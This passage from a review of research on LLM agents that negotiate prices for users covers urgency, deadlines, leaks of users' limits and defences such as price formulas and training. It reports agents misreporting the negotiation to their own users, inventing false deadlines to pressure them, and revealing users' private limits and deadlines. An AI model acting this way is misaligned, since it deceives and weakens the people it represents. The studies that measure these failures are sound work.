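Two versions of the program follow the same pricing rules but word their messages differently. One uses neutral wording throughout, while the other's wording reflects its stance, so it tends to sound warm when conciliatory and pressing when aggressive, with language that suggests urgency or a deadline. A second pair of versions differs in the same way, but its prices react more strongly to the agent. All 13 models got a smaller share when the wording reflected the stance, even though it should have helped them guess what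 the stance was. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, and for nine models it was too large to attribute to chance.

Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and urgent ones disrupted their bargaining. The comparison combines both kinds of message, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The toughest version of the program always sounds tense and urgent, and most models did worst against it. It also has the harshest pricing rules, so this result alone doesn't prove that the wording mattered. To separate the two effects, the experiment included negotiations with only prices and no messages. Removing the messages from the toughest version raised Opus 4.6's share by 6.5 points and Grok's by 6.0. These gains come from 40 negotiations per model without messages and are fairly uncertain, but they are consistent with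 the results across all versions, where Opus's share rose by 3.6 points and Grok's by 4.2.

So an opponent can probably gain a little by sounding impatient. The test didn't measure how much an opponent could gain by inventing a deadline, because the instructions for writing the messages forbade any new deadline or factual claim.

A public reference price made the agents less sensitive to wording. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 11 of the models, using real Amazon products and showing the agents each product's average, lowest and highest past prices. The loss from informative wording shrank for every model, typically by four points, and disappeared for three of them.

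Models have yielded to emotional language before. Shah and colleagues cite NegotiationArena, a test platform from Bianchi and colleagues (2024), for the finding that behavioural cues, including feigned desperation, could raise an agent's payoff by up to 20%. The GPT-4 agents of the time conceded more to an opponent who sounded desperate for a deal, although in theory such an opponent should get worse terms because the other side can hold out. Those models are now very old, but they show that an LLM opponent may not treat signs of urgency as a weakness to exploit.

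### Knowing the opponent without profiting

A seller who recognises the laptop buyer's schedule can wait for its last offer. An LLM agent might recognise an opponent's position equally well and still not know what to do about it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 progressively more information about the counterpart, without messages:

| What the prompt included | GPT-5's share | GPT-4o-mini's share |
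|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the counterpart | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| Its general pricing rules | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| The rules and which version it was | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also its urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| Also its limit price | 96.7% | 18.2% |

Learning the counterpart's urgency and stance raised GPT-5's share by less than three points, and learning the counterpart's limit raised it by a further 33 points. An agent that knows the limit can offer a price just inside it, while one that knows only that the other side is in a hurry still has to work out how far to push. A leaked limit is therefore much more dangerous for a user than leaked urgency, at least when the opponent is a model like GPT-5. The two are harder to separate with a formula-driven agent, because a known deadline may reveal the limit.

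GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from any of this information. Even when given the other side's limit, it got less than a fifth of the surplus.

Accurate estimates did not guarantee better deals either. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest average error in estimating the counterpart's urgency, 0.19 on a scale from zero to one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest, 0.34. Yet Gemini got more than three times as much of the surplus as GPT-4o-mini. The models' overall estimates of the counterpart also failed to improve over the rounds, although each new offer gave them more information.

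In a separate test, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance after every round and gave the models a summary. With the summary, Opus 4.6 and Grok each closed 18% of the gap between their unaided results and those of the best plan the researchers could compute for this counterpart. Opus 4.7 closed 1%, and GPT-4o-mini's gap widened slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models struggle mainly with deciding what to do while the limit is still uncertain, which is the usual situation in a negotiation.

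### What the urgency reversal measured

Half of the 1,200 negotiations with a possible deal used ordinary levels of urgency. In the other half, the counterpart was more urgent than usual. Zhang and colleagues later reran the second half for three models, with the agent under more time pressure than the counterpart. They report that Opus 4.6's share fell from 73.8% to 68.9% and Grok's from 61.4% to 59.5%, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. They describe this as an effect of time pressure on the agent.

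It isn't clear that the agents were under any pressure. If they were, this result would be the most direct measurement available of what urgency costs a strong LLM agent. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they applied the pressure. The simulator assigns the agent an urgency figure, which helps to grade how hard each negotiation is, but the interface printed in the paper doesn't pass that figure on to the agent. It gives the agent its role, its limit, the rounds remaining, the permitted prices, the counterpart's latest offer and message, and the recent history. The prompt contains no instruction to hurry, and the agent's payoff is the difference between the price and its limit, regardless of when the deal is made.

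Comparing the reversed results with those for ordinary urgency suggests a simpler explanation:

| Model | Ordinary urgency | Counterpart more urgent | Agent supposedly more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.8% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 19.1% | 19.2% |

All three models did at least as well in the reversed test as with ordinary urgency. Opus and Grok therefore seem to have scored lower because they lost an unusually easy counterpart. Even an agent that behaved the same way would get less from a counterpart that conceded more slowly.

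The decline is also less certain than it appears. Grok's two results are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Opus's 73.8% doesn't fit its other published results, which imply about 71.8% against urgent counterparts, so its fall may have been about three points rather than five. The reversed runs were also incomplete, covering 541 of 600 negotiations for Opus and 578 for Grok.

The experiment measures how much urgency hurts the programmed counterpart. Averaged over the counterpart's six versions, GLM-5.1 got 3.5 points more of the surplus when the counterpart was more urgent, and Opus 4.7 got 3.2 points more. An agent doesn't need to detect urgency to gain this much, since the fixed program that concedes 1% at a time ignores the counterpart's urgency and still gained 3.4 points. An urgent counterpart is programmed to concede faster, which benefits any agent that stays in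 the negotiation without giving much away.

In the reversed test, Opus made 99.6% of possible deals, Grok 99.8% and GPT-4o-mini 53.7%, all within a percentage point of their earlier rates. To measure how much an agent loses by hurrying, a researcher would need to keep the counterpart the same and change only the agent's instructions or its payoff from delay.

### Announced patience

Liang and Xu came closer to that design by putting a discount factor for each side in the prompts, although this reduces a deal's value gradually and doesn't set a deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in round three is worth 19% less than the same deal in round one. Liang and Xu's agents took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark.

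The strongest models captured 98.9% of the available surplus and the weakest captured 91.0%, but the strongest took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. Those percentages appear to exclude losses from delay. If so, the extra half round would cancel the strongest models' advantage once the discount factor fell below about 0.85. A weaker, faster model might then serve the principal just as well, although the weakest models also accepted more loss-making contracts.

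When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, the models bargained for longer, but the rankings of models and providers stayed the same. The models evidently bargain faster when told that delay reduces their payoff, but not fast enough to match the benchmark.

The announced patience figures had the dominant effect on how the surplus was divided, but the size of that effect depends on how widely the researchers varied the figures, so it isn't a general estimate of how much patience matters. Still, a number in the prompt influenced these agents a great deal, whereas a recession or a growing family hardly influenced the agents in the house negotiations. The models also differed, and both sides could see the patience figures, while the house buyer's circumstances appeared only in its own instructions.

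A principal can choose the discount factor in its agent's prompt, but this doesn't change its true loss from delay. In Rubinstein's model, suppose the laptop buyer's true discount factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.95. If the buyer's agent announces 0.9, the buyer pays $731 and gains $69. If it announces 0.95 and the seller believes it, the price falls to $697 and the gain rises to $103. If the agent announcing 0.95 takes three extra rounds to agree, that gain is worth $75 to the buyer, still more than $69. A fourth extra round reduces it to $67, and the buyer would have done better to announce 0.9. Liang and Xu likewise found that the best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

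## What an agent reveals about its user's deadline and limit

A program that follows a concession formula can reveal its limit only through its offers. An LLM agent also writes messages, and it usually has more information than a formula needs. The laptop buyer might tell it, "I can pay up to $800, and I need it by Friday because I'm moving." The agent needs the price and the date to bargain sensibly, but both, along with the reason for the hurry, stay in the text it uses to write every reply to the seller. The seller can ask the agent for this information instead of fitting a curve to its offers.

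A human representative would probably recognise a question about their client's deadline or limit as a bargaining move. Language models learn mostly from conversations with the person they serve, where a full answer is usually right. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that this habit of helping whoever is speaking is wrong for an agent with a user to protect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Loyal Agents* that an honest, helpful answer can still weaken the user's position.

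### A deadline mentioned in passing

Suppose the laptop buyer's agent makes two offers a day from Monday, so the tenth and last round falls on Friday afternoon. On Wednesday afternoon it offers $650. The seller, whose limit is $600, can accept and gain $50, or hold out for $750 and gain $150 if the buyer eventually pays. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of getting $750 is above one in three. The seller estimates that chance at one in four, so it is about to accept.

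Before it does, the seller asks whether the buyer is in a hurry. The agent replies that there is some flexibility, "but my client moves on Friday". The seller now knows that the buyer needs the laptop by Friday and has little time to find another, and moving is a believable reason for the deadline. The seller raises its estimate to one in two. Holding out is now worth $75 on average, so it refuses the $650.

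If the new estimate is right, half of such buyers pay $750 and the other half get no laptop. The buyer's average gain falls from $150 to $25, while the seller's rises only from $50 to $75. Most of the buyer's loss comes from failed deals, which benefit neither side.

A stated limit would have been worse. After hearing about Friday, the seller still has to guess how much the buyer will pay, and may guess too high. Had the agent said that its client could go up to $800, the seller could have asked for $795 with little risk. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 likewise gained far more from learning its counterpart's limit than from learning its urgency. (With an agent that follows a known concession formula, the date can reveal the limit too.)

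### Leaks of the limit and leaks of the deadline

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) has the best data for separating the two kinds of leak. Liu used SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test 17 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, which acted for simulated people in disputes over refunds and medical bills, rent and salary negotiations, and second-hand sales. Each agent had a limit, up to ten turns, and a file of facts about the person it represented. Some facts were sensitive, such as a diagnosis, and others were bargaining weaknesses (a deadline, a poor alternative or eagerness to settle).

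In Liu's example prompt, the user forbids the agent to agree to more than $3,600 but doesn't ask it to keep that figure secret, so the agent has to work out for itself that it should. The table shows nine of the models, with percentages of the 1,435 negotiations each one conducted.

| Model | Stated the limit | Stated a deadline, poor alternative or eagerness | Agreed to terms worse than the limit |
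|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44% | 13% | 4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 48% | 5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 74% | 3% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 1% | 26% |

Depending on which of the 17 models was used, agents stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and revealed one of the weaknesses in 0% to 13%. This gap may overstate how discreet the agents are about time. Every principal had a limit, but the files contained only 0.9 weaknesses on average, and not all of those were deadlines. Liu's software also searched for distinctive phrases from the file, so it would miss a vague remark such as "we'd like this settled soon". Liu reports one combined figure for the three weaknesses, so the measured rate for deadlines alone can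 be no higher than that figure.

The agents seem to have volunteered most of these limits. In one version of each situation, the counterparty tried to extract a secret, sometimes by asking for the limit. On average, the models stated the limit only about one percentage point more often in that version than with a cooperative counterparty. In one billing dispute, the company offered a credit of $140, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model with the best overall result, asked for $165. Instead of keeping the user's limit of $145 secret, the agent apparently used it as a threat, saying it would file a formal complaint unless the company paid at least that much. The company paid exactly $145.

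To measure the effect of a leak, Liu added a sentence stating the user's limit to the first message sent by each of two small models. Deals were scored from 0, for a deal at the limit, to 1, for the best result a faithful agent could get. When a model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had not leaked the limit on its own, the sentence lowered its score by about 0.3. The sentence also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, by 18 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other, presumably because the counterparty would no longer offer anything better than the limit.

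These losses depend on how Liu programmed the counterparty. Once the agent reveals its user's limit, the counterparty offers that amount and never moves. Once the agent reveals a deadline or another weakness, the counterparty gives it at most half of the surplus. The test therefore assumes that a leaked limit loses the user more than a leaked deadline does. Real opponents may be less ruthless, and Liu cites Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2026) as finding that LLM bargainers often fail to exploit a limit they know. Liu also tested models far weaker than the strongest available, with little or no reasoning.

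### Benchmarks that combine price and time

Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, includes stronger models but does not report a separate rate for deadlines. Li and Shi tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, on 36 scenarios, and tested most of those models on 24 new ones. They ran each scenario under three sets of instructions, two of which told the agent to protect its principal's secrets.

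Nine of the models leaked a secret in 12% of the original conversations and 18% of the new ones. They leaked a private limit, such as a seller's lowest price, in 2% of the original conversations and 9% of the new ones. Even the 9% probably understates the risk in price bargaining, because the scenarios also included workplace mediation and requests from the principal. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B leaked much less, in 3% and 1% of conversations, but they also failed to carry out legitimate requests, such as summarising their own principal's notes, in 67% and 82%.

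Li and Shi classify hints of urgency as "posture", a category that covers any sign that the principal is rushed, motivated or flexible, even if the agent states no fact. In their illustration, a woman selling a car for $15,000 tells her agent to accept no less than $12,000 and to hide both her minimum and her motivation. The agent reveals the $12,000 minimum, then agrees to $11,500 and adds that "she's pretty motivated". That remark could encourage the buyer to push for an even lower price, and a search for dates and numbers would miss it.

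Agents reveal their users' urgency even when nobody is trying to extract it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested groups of three to seven agents on 200 tasks in which they had to agree on a joint proposal while keeping some facts private. In one task, about connecting renewable energy to a power grid, an official privately knew that a large data centre was coming and so needed an agreement within six months. The official's agent, running on GPT-5, told another party that they couldn't stall because a huge new project was on its way.

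GPT-5 agents leaked 35.1% of their private facts when nothing marked those facts as private, and 25.0% when the instructions listed what to keep secret. With the same change, the rate fell from 35.7% to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 56.0% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the leaks were hints. With the secrecy instructions, GPT-5 fully revealed 5.0% of the facts and hinted at another 20.0%. Juneja and colleagues count all kinds of private facts together, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

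### Training an agent to keep secrets

Huang and colleagues tested newer models and then trained three small ones to reveal less about their users. In each test, an agent had to answer one message from a landlord, employer, insurer or other counterparty. A second model, which didn't know the user's secrets, read the reply and listed whatever it could infer. A judge scored from 0 to 1 how much of each secret was recoverable, and weighted the secrets by importance from 1 to 3.

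Suppose the laptop buyer's limit and deadline each have a weight of 3, and the reason for the move has a weight of 1. The sentence about moving on Friday reveals the deadline and the reason but not the limit, so its leakage score is 4/7, or 57%. Revealing only the limit would score 3/7, or 43%, but would probably cost the buyer more. An average leakage score therefore can't show whether an agent tends to reveal dates or prices.

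Training used the same three steps. For each situation, the small model wrote eight replies, the second model drew its inferences and answered as the counterparty, and a judge scored the result. Each reply's reward was its usefulness to the principal minus half its leakage. Training then made the small model more likely to write replies like those that scored above the average of the eight.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
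|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | not trained | 65.0% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | not trained | 65.8% | not trained |

All three trained models leaked less than GPT-5.5, though Qwen3-4B only narrowly, and Llama-3.1-8B also leaked less than Claude Opus 4.8. Both large models were still more useful to the principal. The comparison somewhat favours the trained models, because they had trained against the same model that drew the inferences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 drew them instead, the two trained models that Huang and colleagues checked kept more than 80% of their improvement. The reduction in leakage didn't come from more lying, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before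 and after training.

Some leaks remained, and several involved deadlines. When a credit bureau asked a consumer's trained agent whether it had a particular timeframe, the agent mentioned the next two weeks and explained that the consumer was about to apply for a mortgage. In another case, a tenant had to sign a lease by 18 May and could pay at most $2,850 a month. The agent mentioned neither the date nor the limit, but wrote that it was "very interested" and wanted to proceed "as soon as possible". Huang and colleagues count this as a success because it gives no date, but a landlord might still take it as a reason not to lower the rent.

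Each test also ended after one reply, so the results don't show how long the trained agents would keep withholding an answer if a seller kept asking in different words.

### Budgets and weaker agents

A high limit can weaken an agent's bargaining even if the other side never learns it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and homes. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer's agent also received its user's budget, and the seller's agent received the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer's agent to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. They repeated each purchase with five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

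Agents with large budgets settled more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products. A laptop buyer who enters a limit of $1,000 to be safe might therefore pay more than one who enters $800, even if neither agent mentions the limit.

Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers' agents exceeded their users' budgets, others paid more than the retail price they had been given, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. The models they tested ranged from GPT-3.5 (2022) to o3 and o4-mini (early 2025), and newer ones seem to do better. In Liu's tests, 15 of the 17 models agreed to terms worse than the limit in at most 6% of negotiations, and the two exceptions were the smallest Qwen models.

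Agents have more trouble when the limit changes. In 30% of Liu's situations, the user tightened the limit at turn three, and 15% of the agreements reached after that were worse than the new limit. If a shop cuts its price for the laptop to $720 halfway through the negotiation, the agent may still pay $750 even after the user tells it about the cut.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of giving one side a weaker model. Starting from negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, they replaced one copy with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. The weaker sellers gave the DeepSeek-R1 buyer much larger discounts than the DeepSeek-R1 seller had. The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it leaves out any losses from failed negotiations.

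The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but discounts varied by up to 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Later results are mixed. Liang and Xu's buyers lost little by using a weaker model, but in Project Deal the weaker model cost buyers almost as much as it cost sellers.

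### Keeping the user in the conversation

The agents in these tests mostly received their instructions at the start and then bargained with little or no help. An agent that can consult its user doesn't need to know everything in advance. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the user was absent, the agent's prompt contained the user's preferences. When the user was present, the agent had to ask for them in a private channel, and the user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, had to approve the final deal.

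Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain was 35.8% in a simple game of buying and selling one item, and close to zero in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9 and conceded less with each one. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", so the gain came from what the user said. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, and a real person may well give worse bargaining advice.

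The agents also misstated their users' limits more often when a user was present, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% without a user. Suppose the laptop buyer hopes to pay $700 but could pay $800, and the agent tells the seller that $700 is the maximum. A seller who would accept as little as $600 may believe the agent and lower the price, but one who needs at least $720 may leave, and the buyer then loses a deal worth up to $80. Pan and colleagues found almost no relationship between this tactic and how much the agents earned.

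Some agents put false time pressure on their own users. One said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Such claims occurred in 2.5% of negotiations with a user present, and in 12.1% of those run by Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents misreported the state of the negotiation to their users more often, in 13.0% of cases. So when an agent tells its user about a deadline, the user can't be sure that the other side set it.

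Consulting the user also takes time. The simulated user replied whenever the agent asked, but the laptop buyer might not see a question for several hours, which could use up two of the ten rounds.

### When disclosure helps

A user can lose a deal if the agent keeps their deadline secret. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a customer had to leave a flat by 15 May and needed a moving company. One reply from the trained agent mentioned only "a late spring or early summer timeframe". The researchers present this reply as the clean version because it revealed neither the deadline nor the budget, but a company that relied on it might quote for June. The company needs the date to do the job, but it can quote without knowing the customer's budget or that the customer has contacted nobody else.

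MAGPIE gives some support for openness, since models that leaked more generally completed more of the task. Juneja and colleagues designed each task to be solvable if everyone knew the private facts, which favors disclosure. Even so, GPT-5 leaked the least and generally completed the most, so an agent evidently doesn't have to leak to do well. Comparing each model with itself is more informative. GPT-4's agents all agreed on a proposal in 13.5% of tasks without secrecy instructions and 9.2% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did so in 7.9% and 6.6%. With at most 200 tasks per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

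Moore's experiments with people suggest that negotiators often gain by revealing a final deadline, and the laptop example shows how this could work for an agent. Suppose the agent has not mentioned the move and offers $650 on Friday afternoon, its last chance. A seller who thinks there is an even chance of getting $750 next week refuses, and both sides lose. If the agent says that this is its last offer because its client leaves that evening, a seller who believes it has to choose between a $50 gain and nothing. The seller accepts, and the buyer gets the laptop and $150 of the surplus.

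On Wednesday, the same information gave the seller two more days to hold out. An agent may therefore do better to disclose a deadline when waiting can no longer bring the seller a higher offer, provided that the agent really has stopped conceding and the seller has time to answer. When a seller needs the date earlier, for instance to arrange delivery, the agent can give it without explaining why it matters or revealing how much its client could pay.

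Disclosing a deadline also does little good if neither agent tracks the time. Several models that Sehgal and colleagues tested nearly always missed a time limit that both sides knew from the start.

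## Protecting a user's agent from deadline tactics

If a formula sets every offer and the LLM only puts it into words, a seller can't talk the LLM into a higher price, and the LLM can't reveal the user's limit because it never sees it. The simulated counterpart in TERMS-Bench works this way. Its message template leaves out the counterpart's limit but includes the turn number and the total number of turns, so the LLM could still reveal the deadline.

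### Letting a formula set the price

Nguyen, Wang and Bras propose the same division of labour for freight brokers in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. A broker pays a trucking company, called a carrier, to move a load. For each load, the broker's pricing model supplies a floor, a target and a ceiling. The broker's offers climb from the floor to the target on the usual time-dependent curve, and the ceiling is only a backstop.

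Beta is 3 divided by the spread, which is the gap between floor and target as a percentage of the floor. With a floor of $2,000 and a target of $2,060, the spread is 3% and beta is 1, so the broker concedes linearly. A spread of 1% gives a beta of 3, because there is little to gain by holding out. A spread of 7.5% gives a beta of 0.4. The operator can change the 3.

Fuel prices and other news can change the target during a negotiation. Beta then changes too, and the new curve may give a lower offer than the broker has already made, which carriers take as bad faith. Suppose the broker has offered $2,030 in round five of ten when the pricing model cuts the target to $2,040. The spread is now 2% and beta is 1.5, so the new curve gives $2,028 for round six.

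To avoid withdrawing $2, the method finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer. That offer, $2,030, is three quarters of the way from the floor to the new target, a level the new curve reaches at round 6.5. The method rounds this up to seven and continues along the curve from there. The broker offers $2,032 in round six and $2,034 in round seven, and reaches $2,040 in round nine. If the target had fallen to $2,020, the broker would have stayed at $2,030. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no series of target changes can make the offers fall.

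The paper reports 115,125 simulated negotiations of up to ten rounds, each with one change of target. Of these, 105,000 tested five pricing rules against five kinds of scripted carrier. "Savings" are the fraction of the range between floor and ceiling that the broker keeps. The paper averages savings over completed deals only, whereas the fourth column below counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Rule | Deals | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation | Withdrawn offers per negotiation |
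|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (beta 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 | 0.074 |
| Linear | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 | 0.165 |
| Conceder (beta 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 | 0.262 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional gifts | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 | 0 |
| Beta from the spread | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.449 | 0 |

The new method saves the least per negotiation of the methods compared. Its advantage is that it never withdraws an offer, but the simulations can't show the value of this because the carriers' rules, as the paper describes them, don't penalize withdrawn offers.

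A further test compared the formula with gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter LLM that chose its own prices. The formula saved more per deal (0.690 against 0.642). The LLM made deals in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, average savings were nearly equal, at 0.447 for the LLM and 0.444 for the formula. The LLM withdrew an average of 2.64 offers per negotiation.

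The LLM was given the round number before every message, and its instructions included the line "As the deadline approaches, concede more aggressively to secure the deal." They also included a warning that losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate, and they didn't forbid withdrawing an offer. So the test shows how a small model behaves when its own user tells it to hurry, and changing a few lines of the instructions might have improved its prices.

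Because the LLM was willing to pay more, it won some deals that the formula missed. It reached deals with 32.9% of the hardliner carriers, compared with 4.4% for the formula. A hardliner leaves if the broker hasn't covered 60% of the range by round eight, and the formula normally stops at the 50% target.

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, gave LLMs more help. In their simulated freight market, software enforced each model's price limits and prevented it from withdrawing offers. Nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters still lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best pricing engines and won none. The researchers work for a freight-technology company, and all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result says little about the strongest LLMs of late 2026. Even in this group, Llama 3.3 70B averaged a higher profit as a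 shipper than either engine, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Fixed formulas for raising offers can also work poorly. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) tested buyers whose offers rose in a straight line from 50% to 100% of the budget. With gpt-oss-20b as the buyer and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, this schedule led to a deal in 5.6% of single-product negotiations, compared with 89.3% when gpt-oss-20b chose its own prices. The seller was impatient and left before the offers became attractive. A more patient seller could have waited for the whole budget, so the same schedule risks both missing the deal and overpaying.

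### Carriers that wait for the deadline

One of the scripted carriers in the freight study, the "deadline exploiter", hardly lowers its price until round seven and then drops it quickly. In the smaller comparison with the LLM broker, the formula reached a deal with every one of these carriers, after an average of 8.6 rounds, and saved 0.659. When gpt-oss-20b played the carrier, with instructions to concede in the same way, the formula reached a deal in 71.6% of negotiations and saved 0.589 in those. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the formula saved about a third less against gpt-oss-20b than against the scripted carriers.

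The name is misleading because this carrier also concedes at the end. A carrier exploiting the broker's deadline would refuse everything until round ten and then take the last offer. The formula provides some protection against this because its curve ends at the target. If the ceiling in the earlier example is $2,120, the waiting carrier gets $2,060, whereas it would get $2,120 if the curve ended at the ceiling. The study did not include a carrier that waits this way.

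It also included no carrier that learns from one load to the next, although real carriers may deal with the same broker every week. The spread-based beta may be a weakness against such carriers. The laptop seller could work out the buyer's beta from early offers but needed the deadline to find the limit, whereas a carrier that knows how this broker sets beta doesn't need the deadline. If the first three offers are $2,006, $2,012 and $2,018, the steps are equal, so beta is 1 and the spread must be 3%. Counting back one step gives a floor of $2,000, and adding 3% gives a target of $2,060.

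The broker could replace the 3 with a secret number, but a carrier that had seen a few negotiations run to the last round could calculate it. Changing the target would make that calculation wrong for a while. Even a carrier that calculated the number would learn only the target, not the ceiling, which limits the damage.

An LLM working for the carrier might look for such patterns without being programmed to. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list five tactics before each message and pick the most effective one, given its past interactions with the same opponent. A fair test of the freight formula would use an opponent prompted this way, with a record of earlier loads.

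One of De Avila-Armenta and colleagues' two best engines picks each offer at random from a range in which the expected result stays within 5% of the best, so that a regular counterpart can't recognise its formula. The tournament didn't test this defence, because its engines didn't learn between negotiations. Rani's simulations provide better evidence, showing that random offers made budgets harder to infer but prevented some deals.

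### Training the model to bargain

A trained model sets its own prices and can respond to what the other side writes. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products taken from Amazon listings. Its reward was its share of the surplus if it made a deal and zero if it didn't. Offering more than the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. Each side could send six messages, and both knew this limit.

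The model soon learned to make very low opening offers, and its deal rate fell because sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers a little and started making deals again. Later in training it lowered them again, but by then it argued well enough to keep sellers talking, and its deal rate stayed at about 90%.

The trained model earned an average reward of 0.766 on products it hadn't seen, compared with 0.013 for the untrained version and 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The trained model and GPT-5.4 both made deals in about 92% of the negotiations where one was possible, so the trained model paid less without missing more deals. Against a tougher seller, GPT-5.4, the trained model still earned more than a GPT-5.4 buyer (0.408 against 0.182) but had a lower deal rate (75.0% against 91.4%).

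None of the sellers timed their demands to the deadline. The closest was an "unyielding" seller instructed to refuse almost every offer. Against it, the trained model's reward fell to 0.117 and its deal rate to 40.0%, while GPT-5.4 made a deal in only 6.6% of negotiations and earned close to nothing. Training therefore helped considerably against a stubborn seller, but the trained buyer still lost most of its gains. These tests don't show how the model would respond to a seller who refuses five times and then makes a final demand.

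The reward used in training strongly affects which mistakes an agent makes. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen models in two stages, with a limit of ten rounds per negotiation. Imitating transcripts of simulated negotiations roughly doubled the models' surplus share but made them miss more deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate, but the models paid more and lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

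Gains from training can also shrink when conditions differ from those in training. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen buyer's utility by 0.34 to 0.37 when each side had the same information as in training, but by only 0.10 to 0.22 under three other divisions of information. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues report a sharper drop for one of their engines, a small neural network rather than an LLM, trained only in one-to-one negotiations. As a carrier, it won a load 62% of the time in a balanced market but 16% of the time when customers were scarce. It had never lost a customer to a rival in training. An agent that has never trained against an opponent who waits for the deadline might be just as unprepared.

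Oh and colleagues improved their agents mostly without training. They put a scoring formula in the buyer's prompt and told the model to keep estimating the seller's cost as it bargained. The score, called MERIT, combines the buyer's surplus, the reduction from the seller's first price and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. A failed negotiation scores zero. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b against DeepSeek-V3.2:

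| Method | One product: score | One product: deals | Several products: score | Several products: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| Prompt with MERIT | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Training on dialogues people preferred | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

When there were several products to choose from, most of the improvement came from completing more deals. The score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.63 with the MERIT prompt. The test's nine market types cover topics such as deception, monopoly and payment by instalments, but none is about deadlines.

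### Simpler measures

Most users can't train a model, and many can't replace the software that sets their agent's prices. But they may be able to add a price check, show the agent a clock or change its instructions. The table lists these measures alongside the larger ones.

| Measure | Effect on overpaying | Effect on missed deals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula sets the price | Caps the price where the curve stops | Can cause more | Tested in simulation, but not with an opponent that waits for the last offer |
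| Training | Reduces it | Depends on the reward | Tested, including with stubborn sellers, but not with deadline tactics |
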